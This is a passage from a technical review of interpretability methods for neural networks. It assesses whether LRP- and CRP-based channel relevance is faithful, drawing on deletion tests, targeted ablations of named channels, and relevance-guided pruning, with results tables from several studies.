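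| Coverage, ResNet-18 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 56.5 | 59.3 | 39.5 | 41.6 |
| Coverage, EfficientNet-B0 | 71.3 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection, VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Outlier detection, ResNet-18 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Outlier detection, EfficientNet-B0 | 82.8 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 60.2 |

LRP-ε has the best coverage and outlier detection on all three networks, and no method has sparser prototypes. Its stability is lower than the composite's but above 90%. Dreyer and colleagues therefore chose LRP-ε for the rest of their work. Deletion scores alone would not have justified this choice, because the composite did better than LRP-ε on VGG-16 and at least as well on EfficientNet-B0.

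The gap between LRP-ε and Input×Gradient on EfficientNet-B0 is much wider here than in the deletion test. Coverage drops from 71.3% to 50.8% and stability from 96.1 to 84.1. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the two methods differ by at most 0.5 on any measure.

Coverage and outlier detection measure how well the scores distinguish classes, which is different from faithfulness. Relevance has an advantage over activation on these measures because its calculation starts from a chosen class. In the last layer of ResNet-18, for example, each channel's relevance is its activation times its weight for that class. The relevances therefore carry information about the class that the activations lack, whether or not they predict the effects of removing channels.

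#### Why the recommendations differ

The two recommendations serve different uses of the scores. L-CRP is meant for examining individual predictions, where noise in a single explanation is a serious drawback, so LRP-ε can be too noisy. PCX averages relevances over many images, which removes much of that noise. The averages must still distinguish similar classes, and the smoother rules seem to lose some of the differences needed for this, so LRP-ε can be the best choice for PCX.

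The PCX experiments did not include LRP-γ, and the L-CRP experiments did not measure coverage or outlier detection. PCX also left out GradCAM, on the grounds that it can locate features in an image but cannot compute scores for channels, although the same group had used it to score channels in L-CRP. Because the studies compared different options, their recommendations do not contradict each other, but it is unclear whether LRP-γ would have made better prototypes than LRP-ε.

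The trade-off between the LRP rules did not hold for every network. On VGG-16, the composite was both more faithful than LRP-ε in the deletion test and more stable, though its prototypes were less sparse. Someone using a different network would need to test the rules on it.

### Evidence from newer architectures

No one seems to have replicated either comparison on newer architectures in 2025 or 2026. Xiong and colleagues (2026) used VGG-16 again and tested interactions between layers. The closest follow-up is *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025), which studied CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Its main test used a version with a transformer as the image encoder.

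The deletion and insertion tests used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of channels, because individual neurons in transformers are often hard to interpret. The autoencoder had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active for any image. The tests covered 5,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes, and the text was the class name.

Input×Gradient gave the largest drop in the deletion tests and the fastest recovery in the insertion test. The area under its deletion curve was about 17 (lower is better), compared with about 19 to 21 for ranking by activation and more than 25 for a random order. The random order included only active features, so the other methods did not beat it merely by avoiding features that were already zero. Activation was informative, but adding the gradient improved the ranking.

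Gradient-based scores also beat activation in this transformer, but the test conditions were favourable to them. Dreyer and colleagues tested the output of the last transformer block, which the model only normalises and projects before comparing it with the text. First-order estimates should work well so close to the model's output. The experiment included no LRP rule, so it can't show whether LRP-γ or LRP-ε would do better in such a model.

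In language models, activation and gradient-based scores can select very different features. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranks sparse-autoencoder features in two ways, by activation alone and by a score that also uses the gradient of the output. On average, only 18.06% of the top features by activation were also top features in the second ranking.

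## Removing channels that have been given a name

Deletion and insertion tests don't take the channels' names into account. A targeted test removes only the channels with a particular name and checks whether the output changes as we would expect from that name. For example, if a detector uses dogs to find frisbees, removing its "dog" channels should lower a frisbee's score when there is a dog in the photograph and have little effect when there isn't.

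### How channels get their names

The traditional way to name a channel is Activation Maximization. The network processes a large set of photographs, and a person looks at the few that activate the channel most strongly and decides what they have in common. Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with CRP, selects the photographs by relevance instead. The two methods score each photograph $x$ by

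$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_p a_p(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_p R_p(x),$$

where $p$ runs over the channel's positions and $R_p$ is the relevance for a chosen class, usually the correct one. Both methods have a variant that takes the maximum over positions instead of the sum.

The selections differ because a strongly active channel may contribute nothing. Suppose two channels P and Q feed a unit that computes ReLU(P − Q). In a photograph with P = 5 and Q = 6, the unit is off and P receives no relevance from it. In a photograph with P = 3 and Q = 1, the unit is on and P receives relevance. As illustrations of P, Activation Maximization ranks the first photograph higher and RelMax ranks the second higher.

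The name someone gives a channel can depend on whether its example photographs are chosen by activation or by relevance, as channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16 shows. Of the ten classes that activate it most strongly on average, eight are vehicles, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The classes it is most relevant to are alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the top alligator photograph, it is the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the photograph that activates it most, which shows an ambulance, it ranks 27th, with 0.8%. Someone might call the channel "colourful cars" after seeing only the photographs chosen by activation, but "grey scales" after seeing only those chosen by relevance.

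RelMax also depends less on the choice between sum and maximum. For another VGG-16 channel, both RelMax variants and the maximum activation select bow ties and neckties, but the summed activation selects round orange shapes. To make the common element easier to see, Achtibat and colleagues crop each photograph to the area that can affect the channel and black out the parts where the channel's heatmap is weak.

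A name based on RelMax describes what a channel supports and may miss what it suppresses. In the photograph with P = 5 and Q = 6, Q keeps the unit switched off but gets no relevance from it, so RelMax would not select the photograph to illustrate Q. Because RelMax selects for the highest relevance, it also leaves out photographs in which a channel counts against the class.

Errors in the relevance scores can also make a name from RelMax wrong. If an LRP rule wrongly gives a channel high relevance in photographs with watermarks, RelMax will select those photographs and the channel will look like a watermark detector. When relevance scores are used both to choose channels and to name them, the change in the output after removal is the only evidence independent of those scores.

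### Watermarks and bare skin

Achtibat and colleagues ran two targeted tests on single photographs. The first used the photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, for which filter 361 was among the most relevant filters. They wanted to know whether the network, a VGG-16, recognised the safe by the watermark. That would make the watermark a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data.

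To find the channels that respond to the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues summed the values of each channel's CRP heatmap over the watermark and took the 20 channels with the highest totals. They set these channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in the four most likely classes. The removals lowered the confidence in "safe", but the network still recognised the safe. They conclude that the watermark helped but was not decisive, and that the network also relied on other features.

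This reading is reasonable, but other channels in the layer may also have carried information about the watermark. The selection depended on the heatmaps, so a heatmap that marked the wrong pixels could have put the wrong channels on the list. Erasing the watermark from the photograph and running the network again would show how much the watermark mattered without relying on heatmaps.

VGG-16 classified the second photograph, of a man standing in water, as "swimming trunks". Of the five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer, Achtibat and colleagues associated three (222, 44 and 389) with the upper body, skin and hair, and two (22 and 187) with water. None seemed to represent the trunks. They selected the 20 most relevant channels in the area of bare skin and removed them in order. The confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly, which they took to confirm that the network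 relied on skin.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 20 highly relevant channels from this layer ruins almost any prediction. In a separate experiment on 250 photographs, Achtibat and colleagues removed channels from the same layer in order of relevance, regardless of concept. On average, the output for the predicted class had fallen by 85% after 14 removals, 90% after 16 and 95% after 20. The "skin" selection included the five channels most relevant across the whole photograph, two of which had been named after water, so a steep fall was likely whether or not the names were right.

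The larger experiment also shows that a channel's share of the relevance is a poor guide to the effect of removing several channels at once. The 58 most relevant channels held 85% of the positive relevance on average, but removing 14 channels was enough to lower the output by 85%.

### Inserting and replacing a band-aid

Achtibat and colleagues also changed a concept without switching off whole channels. They used a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs with diagnoses. Some of the photographs show colourful band-aids next to the lesion. CRP analysis suggested that the network used the band-aids, mainly through channel 248 in the last convolutional layer.

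To insert a band-aid, they took the layer's activations $Z_{\text{band}}$ from a photograph with a band-aid and blended them into the activations $Z$ of a photograph without one:

$$Z(\alpha) = Z + \alpha\, M \circ (Z_{\text{band}} - Z).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the band-aid is and 0 elsewhere, $\circ$ is element-wise multiplication, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Inserting the band-aid into 160 randomly chosen photographs raised the average score most for melanocytic nevus (a common mole) and lowered it most for melanoma. In some cases it changed the diagnosis. Channels 248, 506 and 331, which respond to band-aids, gained relevance.

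The reverse experiment used 25 photographs with band-aids. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the band-aid's activations with averaged activations from a photograph of plain skin. The score for nevus fell, and channels 248, 506 and 152 lost relevance. Insertions in the first layer and a middle layer had effects similar to insertions in the last layer.

This is much better evidence about the concept than the two photographs, because it covers many images and reversing the change reverses the effect. It is weaker evidence about channel 248, because the insertion changed every channel in the masked area and any of them could have changed the diagnosis. Copying only channel 248, and then all the channels except 248, would show how much it contributed.

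The changes in relevance are also partly automatic. If the backward pass starts from the class whose score rose, conservation requires total relevance to rise too, so some channels must gain relevance. Pasting in a band-aid makes the channels that respond to band-aids more active, so ranking channels by activation would probably have picked out the same ones. The finding supports naming these channels "band-aid" more than it supports ranking channels by relevance instead of activation.

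### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

The 2022 preprint on L-CRP by Dreyer and colleagues contains the clearest targeted tests. They noticed that dog channels were relevant when the YOLOv6 detector found a frisbee. When they edited the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee.

They then set the dog channels to zero in photographs of frisbees. The frisbee logit fell by about 6% when a dog was present and didn't change significantly when there was no dog. The photographs without dogs make this test more informative than the one with swimming trunks, because if the channels supported frisbees in general, removing them should have lowered the logit in both groups.

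The control is limited because setting a channel to zero has no effect if it is already at zero. The lack of an effect in the group without dogs may therefore mean only that the channels were inactive there. That would be evidence that they respond to dogs, which supports the name. The 6% fall in the group with dogs is the evidence that the detector uses them.

That fall is small. For a detection with a logit of 2, it would lower the class probability from about 88% to 87%. Editing out the dog had a much larger effect, but this result comes from a single photograph, and the edit also changed everything else the network computed from that area. The two results therefore do not show what fraction of the dog's influence passed through the channels that Dreyer and colleagues removed.

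Removing "person" channels lowered the scores of surfboards more than removing "surfboard" channels lowered the scores of people. In some photographs, the detector missed the surfboard after only three background channels were removed. The asymmetry fits the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. A network can therefore gain more from using people to find surfboards than from using surfboards to find people.

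Such counts are available before the experiment, so they can be used to predict how much removing one class's channels will affect another class, for many pairs of classes. If the predictions held across dozens of pairs, the result would be hard to explain by a lucky choice of example.

### Perturbing the background

In another experiment in the L-CRP preprint, Dreyer and colleagues changed the image and recorded the channel's relevance, instead of removing a channel and recording the output. They wanted to know whether CRP can distinguish channels that respond to an object from those that respond to its surroundings.

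They gave each channel $c$ a context score, the share of its positive heatmap values that lies outside the object's box or mask, averaged over $n$ detections:

$$C_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive values outside the object in } x_i}{\text{all positive values in } x_i}.$$

They then disturbed the background with noise or uniform colours, at full or half strength, and measured how much the channel's relevance changed. With $\tilde x_i$ as the disturbed image, the background sensitivity is

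$$S_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|R_c(x_i) - R_c(\tilde x_i)|}{\max\{|R_c(x_i)|,\, |R_c(\tilde x_i)|\}}.$$

A channel whose relevance drops from 2 to 0.5 has a sensitivity of 0.75 for that image. If the heatmaps are right, channels with a high context score should also be sensitive to the background. The table compares sensitivity with context scores from three kinds of heatmap, giving the correlation and then the root mean square difference (lower is better).

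| Map | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmap of the input | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the channel | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation within the channel | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The experiment is valuable because it tests the heatmaps, which most ablation experiments do not. CRP's heatmaps did best on every measure, but their correlation was only 0.05 to 0.09 higher than that of activation maps, so activation maps order the channels almost as well. However, activation maps overestimate how much the network uses context, because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, responds to every giraffe in the photograph, including those outside the box.

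The difference of 0.17 is harder to interpret because the two numbers need not be equal. A channel with 40% of its heatmap in the background needn't lose 40% of its relevance when noise half covers that background. The sensitivity also includes changes unrelated to the channel's own location. If the disturbance lowers the detector's logit from 10 to 7 and all channels keep their shares, every channel has a sensitivity of 0.3, even one that responds only to the object.

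The experiment also compares one relevance measure with another, so it shows that CRP's heatmaps are consistent with changes in CRP's scores but can't show that either reflects the effect on the output. Recording how much the logit falls when each channel is removed, before and after the disturbance, would connect the test to the network's behaviour.

### What makes a targeted test informative

Removing a channel removes all of its effects, so a drop in the output is evidence that the channel matters, but not that its name is right. Suppose a channel responds to thin white lines. In the photograph of the safe, the watermark contributes 2 to the class score through this channel, and the bright edges of the door contribute 3. Setting the channel to zero lowers the score by 5. Someone who had named the channel "watermark" would attribute the whole drop to the watermark, although 3 of the 5 came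 from the door.

A second photograph solves this problem. Let $x$ be the original, let $x'$ be the same photograph with the watermark erased, and let $f_{\setminus c}$ be the score without the channel. The watermark's effect through the channel is then

$$\big[f(x) - f_{\setminus c}(x)\big] - \big[f(x') - f_{\setminus c}(x')\big],$$

which is 5 − 3 = 2 in the example. Photographs with and without dogs serve the same purpose less precisely, because they differ in other ways as well.

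The test also needs other channels for comparison. Removing random channels with similar activations shows how much damage an intervention of that size does regardless of the name. Channels with similar relevance but different names are a stricter control. Removing them may lower the score just as much, but the effect should not depend on whether the photograph contains a watermark. For the swimming trunks, a suitable control would have been an equal number of highly relevant channels unrelated to skin.

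When removing channels has no effect, it helps to know whether their layer matters at all. Achtibat and colleagues set every channel of one layer in a ResNet34 to zero, and the average confidence stayed above 80% because of the network's shortcut connections. The layer received only about 0.6% of the relevance. A test in this layer would find no concept decisive, even one the network relied on heavily in other layers.

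The researcher should write down the expected result before removing any channels and choose the photographs by a fixed rule. People can easily find a plausible name for a channel after seeing which prediction it affects, and a single striking photograph may be the best of hundreds.

In practice, obtaining the control photographs can be the main obstacle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Most of these methods need labels marking which images contain the shortcut, and a targeted ablation needs the same labels for its controls. They found that labelling by hand is often infeasible, and that an automated alternative, clustering LRP heatmaps, worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which few images lacked the usual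 combination of shortcut and class.

Their study describes CRP as one of several explanation methods, but none of the five corrections removes channels that CRP selected. It therefore provides little evidence about channel relevance. It does suggest a practical way to test a "watermark" channel, by checking that removing it improves predictions for images in which the watermark is misleading.

### Channels with several meanings

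Filter 361 responds to watermarks, puma whiskers and spider webs, so no single name would predict its effect on every class. Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing such a filter to stop a network from relying on watermarks could harm the classes that use the filter legitimately. They suggest correcting only the affected classes.

A channel's role can change with the class even if it always detects the same pattern. Dreyer and colleagues describe a YOLOv6 channel that detects a wavy texture found in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for birds but part of the background for boats. Naming the channel "waves" would be accurate for boats but misleading for beds and birds. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend computing context scores separately for each class.

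RelMax can help here by selecting reference images for one class at a time. For one VGG-16 channel, the top classes are strawberry, ambulance and hen. The reference images show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head, so "red" is a better name for the channel than any of the objects.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found that units with several unrelated meanings are rare in networks trained on ImageNet. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that a network need not learn a separate, understandable concept in each channel, and cite evidence against the assumption that it does.

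One response is to split a channel. Achtibat and colleagues use CRP to trace a channel's relevance back to the channels below it. In one photograph, a VGG-16 channel they call "animal on branch" received its input from channels for feathers, fur or threads together with channels for horizontal structures, though they note that other combinations could also activate it. PURE (2024), from the group that developed CRP, builds on this idea by grouping a channel's reference images according to the lower-level channels relevant to its activation and treating each group as a separate virtual channel. An ablation could then block only the inputs from one group and leave the channel's other functions intact.

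### Concepts spread over several channels

The opposite problem occurs when several channels share a concept. The relevance of at least four channels changed along with the band-aid, so removing channel 248 alone might leave most of the network's representation of the band-aid intact.

To find related channels, Achtibat and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of each pair's activation maps on the reference images of both channels and average the results. A value near 1 means that the channels are active in the same places. They used this method to find the four "button" filters in VGG-16, which respond alike but have different relevance for remote controls and laptops.

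Removing such a group as a whole can hide its importance. Suppose two filters for round buttons add 3 and 2 to the score for "remote control", and a filter for keyboards lowers it by 4. If the effects add up, removing all three lowers the score by only 1, which would suggest that buttons hardly matter. Removing the keyboard filter alone would test the interpretation directly. If the relevances are faithful, the score for "remote control" should rise and the score for "laptop" should fall.

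Another group of filters shows how easily a name can be wrong. Achtibat and colleagues identified four filters for the legs of dogs and other animals and described each by the colour and length of the fur. They then selected the filters that the network used strongly for two photographs of dogs.

| Filter | Name | Brown, long-haired dog | Bright, short-haired dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | Dark, long fur | | |
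| 328 | Bright, long fur | | Strongly used |
| 359 | Dark, short fur | Strongly used | |
| 282 | Bright, short fur | Strongly used | Strongly used |

Judging by the filters' names, filter 139 should have high relevance for the brown, long-haired dog. But the two filters that Achtibat and colleagues highlight are both named after short fur. The figure's caption may contain a mistake. If it doesn't, the names don't fully describe what these filters respond to, even though they came from RelMax and seemed to fit the reference images.

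### Networks whose concept contributions add up exactly

FaCT avoids the uncertainty about LRP rules by changing the network. Its layers use B-cos units, which multiply the usual weighted sum by a measure of how well the input matches the weights. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, the unit's output is

$$f(x) = w^{\mathsf T}x \cdot |\cos(w, x)|^{B-1},$$

where $B$ controls how strongly a poor match reduces the output. There is no bias term. For any given input, the second factor is just a number, so each part of the input makes a definite contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. This remains true when many such layers follow one another.

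FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder in a middle layer and uses its features as concepts. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction from these concepts, so the class score is exactly the sum of their contributions. In one example, a "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions outperform earlier, approximate estimates of a concept's importance.

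Even when concept relevances sum exactly to the output, they don't give the effect of removing a concept. Consider a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and two concepts with activations 3 and 4. The activations align perfectly with the weights, so the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Removing either concept takes away its term and also worsens the alignment, so the output falls by more than that term.

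| | First concept | Second concept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Fall in the output when removed | 2.44 | 3.92 | 6.36 |

The same gap appeared with LRP-0, whose scores also add up to the class score in a ReLU network without biases. FaCT's advantage is that the network computes its output from the concepts themselves, so the explanation leaves nothing out. But this doesn't show whether channel relevances are faithful in an existing VGG-16, which isn't built this way.

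FaCT also introduces the C²-score, which checks whether a concept has a single meaning without anyone having to name it. For each image, the score takes the features that DINOv2, a separate vision model, computes for the areas where the concept is active. It then measures how similar these features are across images and subtracts the similarity for a random concept. A channel for both cars and reptile skin should score lower than one for cars alone. A low score would be a reason to avoid giving the channel any single name. Even if the score were high, the chosen name could still be wrong.

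### Used by the network or informative about the outcome

A unit can be relevant to a network's prediction without containing information about the true outcome. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) distinguishes these two properties with a statistical procedure called CUTTIE. CUTTIE groups a layer's units into a tree of clusters and tests, from the top down, whether a cluster's scores (activations or CRP relevances) contain information about the true outcome that the other units' scores lack. It limits the chance of any false finding in the whole tree.

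In a simulation with 32 units that detect short DNA patterns, 16 patterns affected the outcome and the network used 16 units, but only eight of the units it used detected patterns that affected the outcome. In the basic version of the simulation, CUTTIE with CRP relevances found these eight reliably when it had enough data. The eight units with the highest average relevance almost always included some that the network used but that had no connection to the outcome.

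The network did use those units, so a faithful relevance score should rank them highly. The simulation therefore shows why a faithful score can't establish that a network relies on the right features. It doesn't test whether relevance is faithful in a deep network, because the units fed directly into a linear output, where relevance is easy to compute correctly.

The study also used CUTTIE on a network that predicts which stretches of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types, and it selected 112 of 352 units. The units' names came from a database of known DNA patterns, which makes them less subjective than a person's impression of eight photographs. Many of the names fitted what was already known about the cell types for which the units were relevant, which supports the names with evidence from outside the network. For instance, a unit relevant for the endoderm, an early tissue layer,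 matched the pattern for GATA2, a protein with a known role there. To test whether the network depends on this unit as its name suggests, one could remove it and check whether the prediction for the endoderm falls more than the others.

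## Pruning networks by relevance

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by permanently removing parts that have little effect on its performance. It also tests channel relevance, because removing the lowest-ranked channels should do little damage if the scores are faithful. Pruning removes the least relevant channels first, unlike a deletion test, which starts with the most relevant. For one image and one layer, pruning goes through the same states as an insertion test, but in reverse order.

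In practice, researchers average each channel's relevance over a set of reference images, usually rank the channels of all layers together, and measure the network's accuracy instead of one class score. Each of these choices can hide errors or create them:

- A channel with a relevance of +5 in half the images and −5 in the rest averages zero, so it goes first even though it matters in every image.
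- The accuracy stays the same as long as the correct class keeps the highest score, however far that score falls.
- Conservation gives every layer the same total relevance, so channels in narrow layers get more on average. VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first convolutional layer and 512 in its last, so an average channel in the first gets eight times as much, whatever its importance.

### Pruning by Explaining

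Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) introduced LRP as a pruning criterion in *Pruning by Explaining*. They used LRP-z+ in every layer and summed each filter's relevance over positions and reference images. Each backward pass started with a relevance of 1 for the correct class instead of the class score, so that images the network was unsure about counted as much as the others. They removed the 5% of filters with the lowest totals, recomputed the relevances and repeated the process.

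They compared LRP with three other criteria. The first was the size of a filter's weights, which requires no images, and the second was the size of the gradient. The third, called Taylor expansion, is a first-order estimate of how much removing the filter would change the loss, the error that training minimises. It is essentially Input×Gradient with the loss in place of the class score. All three needed rescaling within each layer. Without it, pruning sometimes removed so many filters from one layer that the input no longer reached the output.

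Yeom and colleagues removed 1,000 of 3,000 neurons at once from small networks that classified points in a plane. Before pruning, accuracy on three datasets was 99.9%, 100% and 95.0%. With five reference points per class, pruning by LRP kept accuracy close to this, at 99.9%, 99.9% and 91.9%, while pruning by Taylor expansion reduced it to 84.7%, 87.2% and 77.3%. Pruning by weight size did nearly as well as LRP, with 99.6%, 97.1% and 91.0%.

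Yet LRP and weight size identified mostly different neurons as least important. Their sets of the 250 lowest-ranked neurons overlapped by between 0.2% and 9.8%, while two random selections would overlap by about 8.3%. A network with many spare neurons can thus be pruned successfully in very different ways, so good accuracy after pruning doesn't show that the removed neurons were the least important.

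#### Results with retraining

Yeom and colleagues then pruned four image classifiers on five datasets, retraining after each step. The table gives the test accuracy of VGG-16 in percent, with the share of filters removed in brackets.

| Dataset | Unpruned | LRP | Taylor | Gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 15 (55%) | 88.59 | **83.99** | 83.00 | 82.72 | 82.07 |
| Event 8 (55%) | 95.95 | **93.29** | 91.79 | 90.55 | 90.19 |
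| Cats and Dogs (60%) | 99.36 | **98.24** | 97.54 | 97.19 | 97.90 |
| Oxford Flowers (70%) | 82.26 | **74.59** | 72.11 | 70.53 | 71.84 |
| CIFAR-10 (30%) | 91.04 | **93.42** | 93.29 | 93.05 | 93.36 |

LRP was best on every dataset, but by less than three percentage points. Its lead was larger on ResNet-50, where it reached 94.22% on Event 8, compared with 88.27% for the next-best method. Each method removed the same number of filters, but the pruned networks needed different amounts of computation. LRP removed more filters near the output, while Taylor expansion and the gradient removed more near the input, where each filter requires more computation. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 pruned by LRP needed about 50% more computation than the one pruned by Taylor expansion.

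Retraining makes these results weak evidence of faithfulness because it can repair the damage from a bad ranking. Suppose channels D and E are identical, and the next layer gives D a weight of 3 and E a weight of 0. LRP correctly gives all the relevance to D. Removing D eliminates its contribution to the score, but retraining can restore it by raising E's weight to 3. The final accuracy would be the same as if E had been removed. On CIFAR-10, the pruned networks beat the original whichever of the four pruning criteria was used, so the gain did not depend on using relevance.

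#### Results without retraining

Yeom and colleagues also pruned networks without retraining, so the remaining weights stayed as they were when LRP computed the scores. They limited the task to three random ImageNet classes, used ten reference images per class and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. LRP's largest lead over Taylor expansion at any pruning rate was 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. Its largest leads over weight size on the same networks were 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points, respectively.

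The comparison with weight size is somewhat unfair, because a filter's weights contain no information about which three classes matter. A score computed from images of those classes has an advantage even if it is only roughly right. Ranking filters by activation would have used the same information, but Yeom and colleagues did not test it.

### Searching for the rule that prunes best

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, searched for the LRP rules that make pruning work best. They divided each network into four parts, from the lowest layers to the final dense ones, and tried different rules in each. They also tried ranking channels by signed and by absolute relevance. The search maximised average accuracy over 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%, again for three ImageNet classes and without retraining.

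The table gives this average accuracy, then the percentage of filters each method could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy. The filter percentages are accurate to about three points. The "faithful" composite, which earlier work recommended for heatmaps, uses LRP-z+ in the dense layers and LRP-ε elsewhere.

| Network | Best rules found | "Faithful" composite | LRP-z+ | Integrated Gradients | Random |
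|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.61 / 26 | 0.58 / 23 | 0.58 / 21 | 0.43 / 7 | 0.40 / 6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.61 / 28 | 0.57 / 23 | 0.53 / 17 | 0.50 / 16 | 0.35 / 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 / 41 | 0.68 / 40 | 0.57 / 18 | 0.53 / 20 | 0.37 / 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.72 / 45 | 0.71 / 45 | 0.67 / 27 | 0.47 / 15 | 0.37 / 5 |

LRP-ε performed best in the convolutional layers of all four networks. The best ranking always used absolute relevance, which removes channels with relevance near zero first and keeps those that strongly oppose a class. On VGG-16, changing whether the ranking used absolute relevance shifted the average accuracy by 0.120, while changing the rule in one part of the network shifted it by at most 0.075.

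The success of LRP-ε is hard to reconcile with the poor results of Taylor expansion in the earlier study. In these ReLU networks, LRP-ε is almost the same as Input×Gradient, which differs from Taylor expansion mainly in using the class score instead of the loss. That difference may be important because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class, so such images hardly affect the Taylor ranking. The rescaling within layers may also have hurt Taylor expansion.

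Hatefi and colleagues did not test Input×Gradient, so their results don't show that LRP-ε prunes better than a simple gradient-based score. They also did not test activation because, they said, Yeom and colleagues had already shown that explanation methods were better. But the earlier study had no activation baseline, so neither study provides evidence that relevance prunes better than activation.

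#### Transformers and heatmaps

The best rules varied more in ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. For neurons in its linear layers, a mixture of LRP-ε, LRP-γ and an αβ rule reached an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for LRP-ε alone and 0.59 for random pruning. For attention heads, LRP-ε matched the best mixture at 0.85, while LRP-z+ scored 0.74, slightly worse than random pruning at 0.76. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) later extended LRP-based pruning to large language models.

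Rules that prune well don't necessarily give good heatmaps. In ViT-B-16, the best pruning rules produced noisier heatmaps than a composite designed for heatmaps, and did worse when Hatefi and colleagues perturbed pixels in about 1,000 images. The heatmap composite reached only 0.75 when pruning linear layers. LRP-ε also tends to give noisy heatmaps in convolutional networks. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that its channel scores are better because the middle layers are less noisy and summing over positions cancels some of the noise.

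### Why relevance needs recomputing

Removing channels changes how much the remaining ones matter. Suppose two channels D and E, both with activation 1, produce the output

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(D + E) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D + E - 1) = 1.$$

Either channel D or channel E alone is enough to keep the output at 1, and LRP-0 gives both a relevance of 0. A ranking computed once would put both at the bottom, and removing them would reduce the output to 0. If LRP runs again after D is removed, E gets a relevance of 1 and moves up the ranking.

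Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, show how much this can matter. They measured how cutting each channel's outgoing connections changed the probability of the correct class. One version ranked all channels once by this effect. The other worked backwards from the output, removing unimportant channels along the way, so that each new measurement took earlier removals into account. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve without retraining, on a scale from 0 to 100.

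| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 |
| Measured effects, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| Measured effects, updated during pruning | 72.1 | 80.3 |

On ResNet-18, pruning by LRP relevance worked better than ranking channels once by the measured effect of removing each and pruning in that order. Pruning is therefore a poor test of whether relevance predicts the effect of removing one channel. A score could predict all of these effects perfectly and still fail when many channels are removed.

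LRP did worse than random on ResNet-50, which conflicts with the results of Hatefi and colleagues. One possible reason is that Bauvin and colleagues removed channels instead of setting them to zero. Shortcut connections in a ResNet tie channels in different layers together, so removing one channel means removing its counterparts too. The studies also used different numbers of classes, and Bauvin and colleagues measured pruning by the share of parameters removed rather than the share of filters.

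#### Cascading losses of accuracy

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, argue that recomputing relevance and removing a fixed percentage of filters at each step can progressively weaken the signal for a class. If one step weakens that signal, less relevance flows back from the class's output. The filters that support the class then rank lower, so the next step removes more of them and weakens the signal further.

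Their remedy is to monitor the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which drops sharply when any class does badly. Accuracies of 100% and 80% give a mean of 89%, whereas 100% and 0% give 0%. If the mean falls after a step, the method halves the number of filters to remove. Once that number reaches one, the method tries up to ten low-ranked filters and removes the one whose removal leaves the highest mean.

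Yasui and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes with 30 reference images per class. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve.

| Network | LRP, ranked once | LRP, recomputed | LRP, recomputed with accuracy control | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.719 | 0.749 | **0.864** | 0.429 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.698 | 0.752 | **0.839** | 0.394 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.759 | 0.751 | **0.850** | 0.439 |
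| ResNet-50 | 0.808 | 0.796 | **0.870** | 0.362 |

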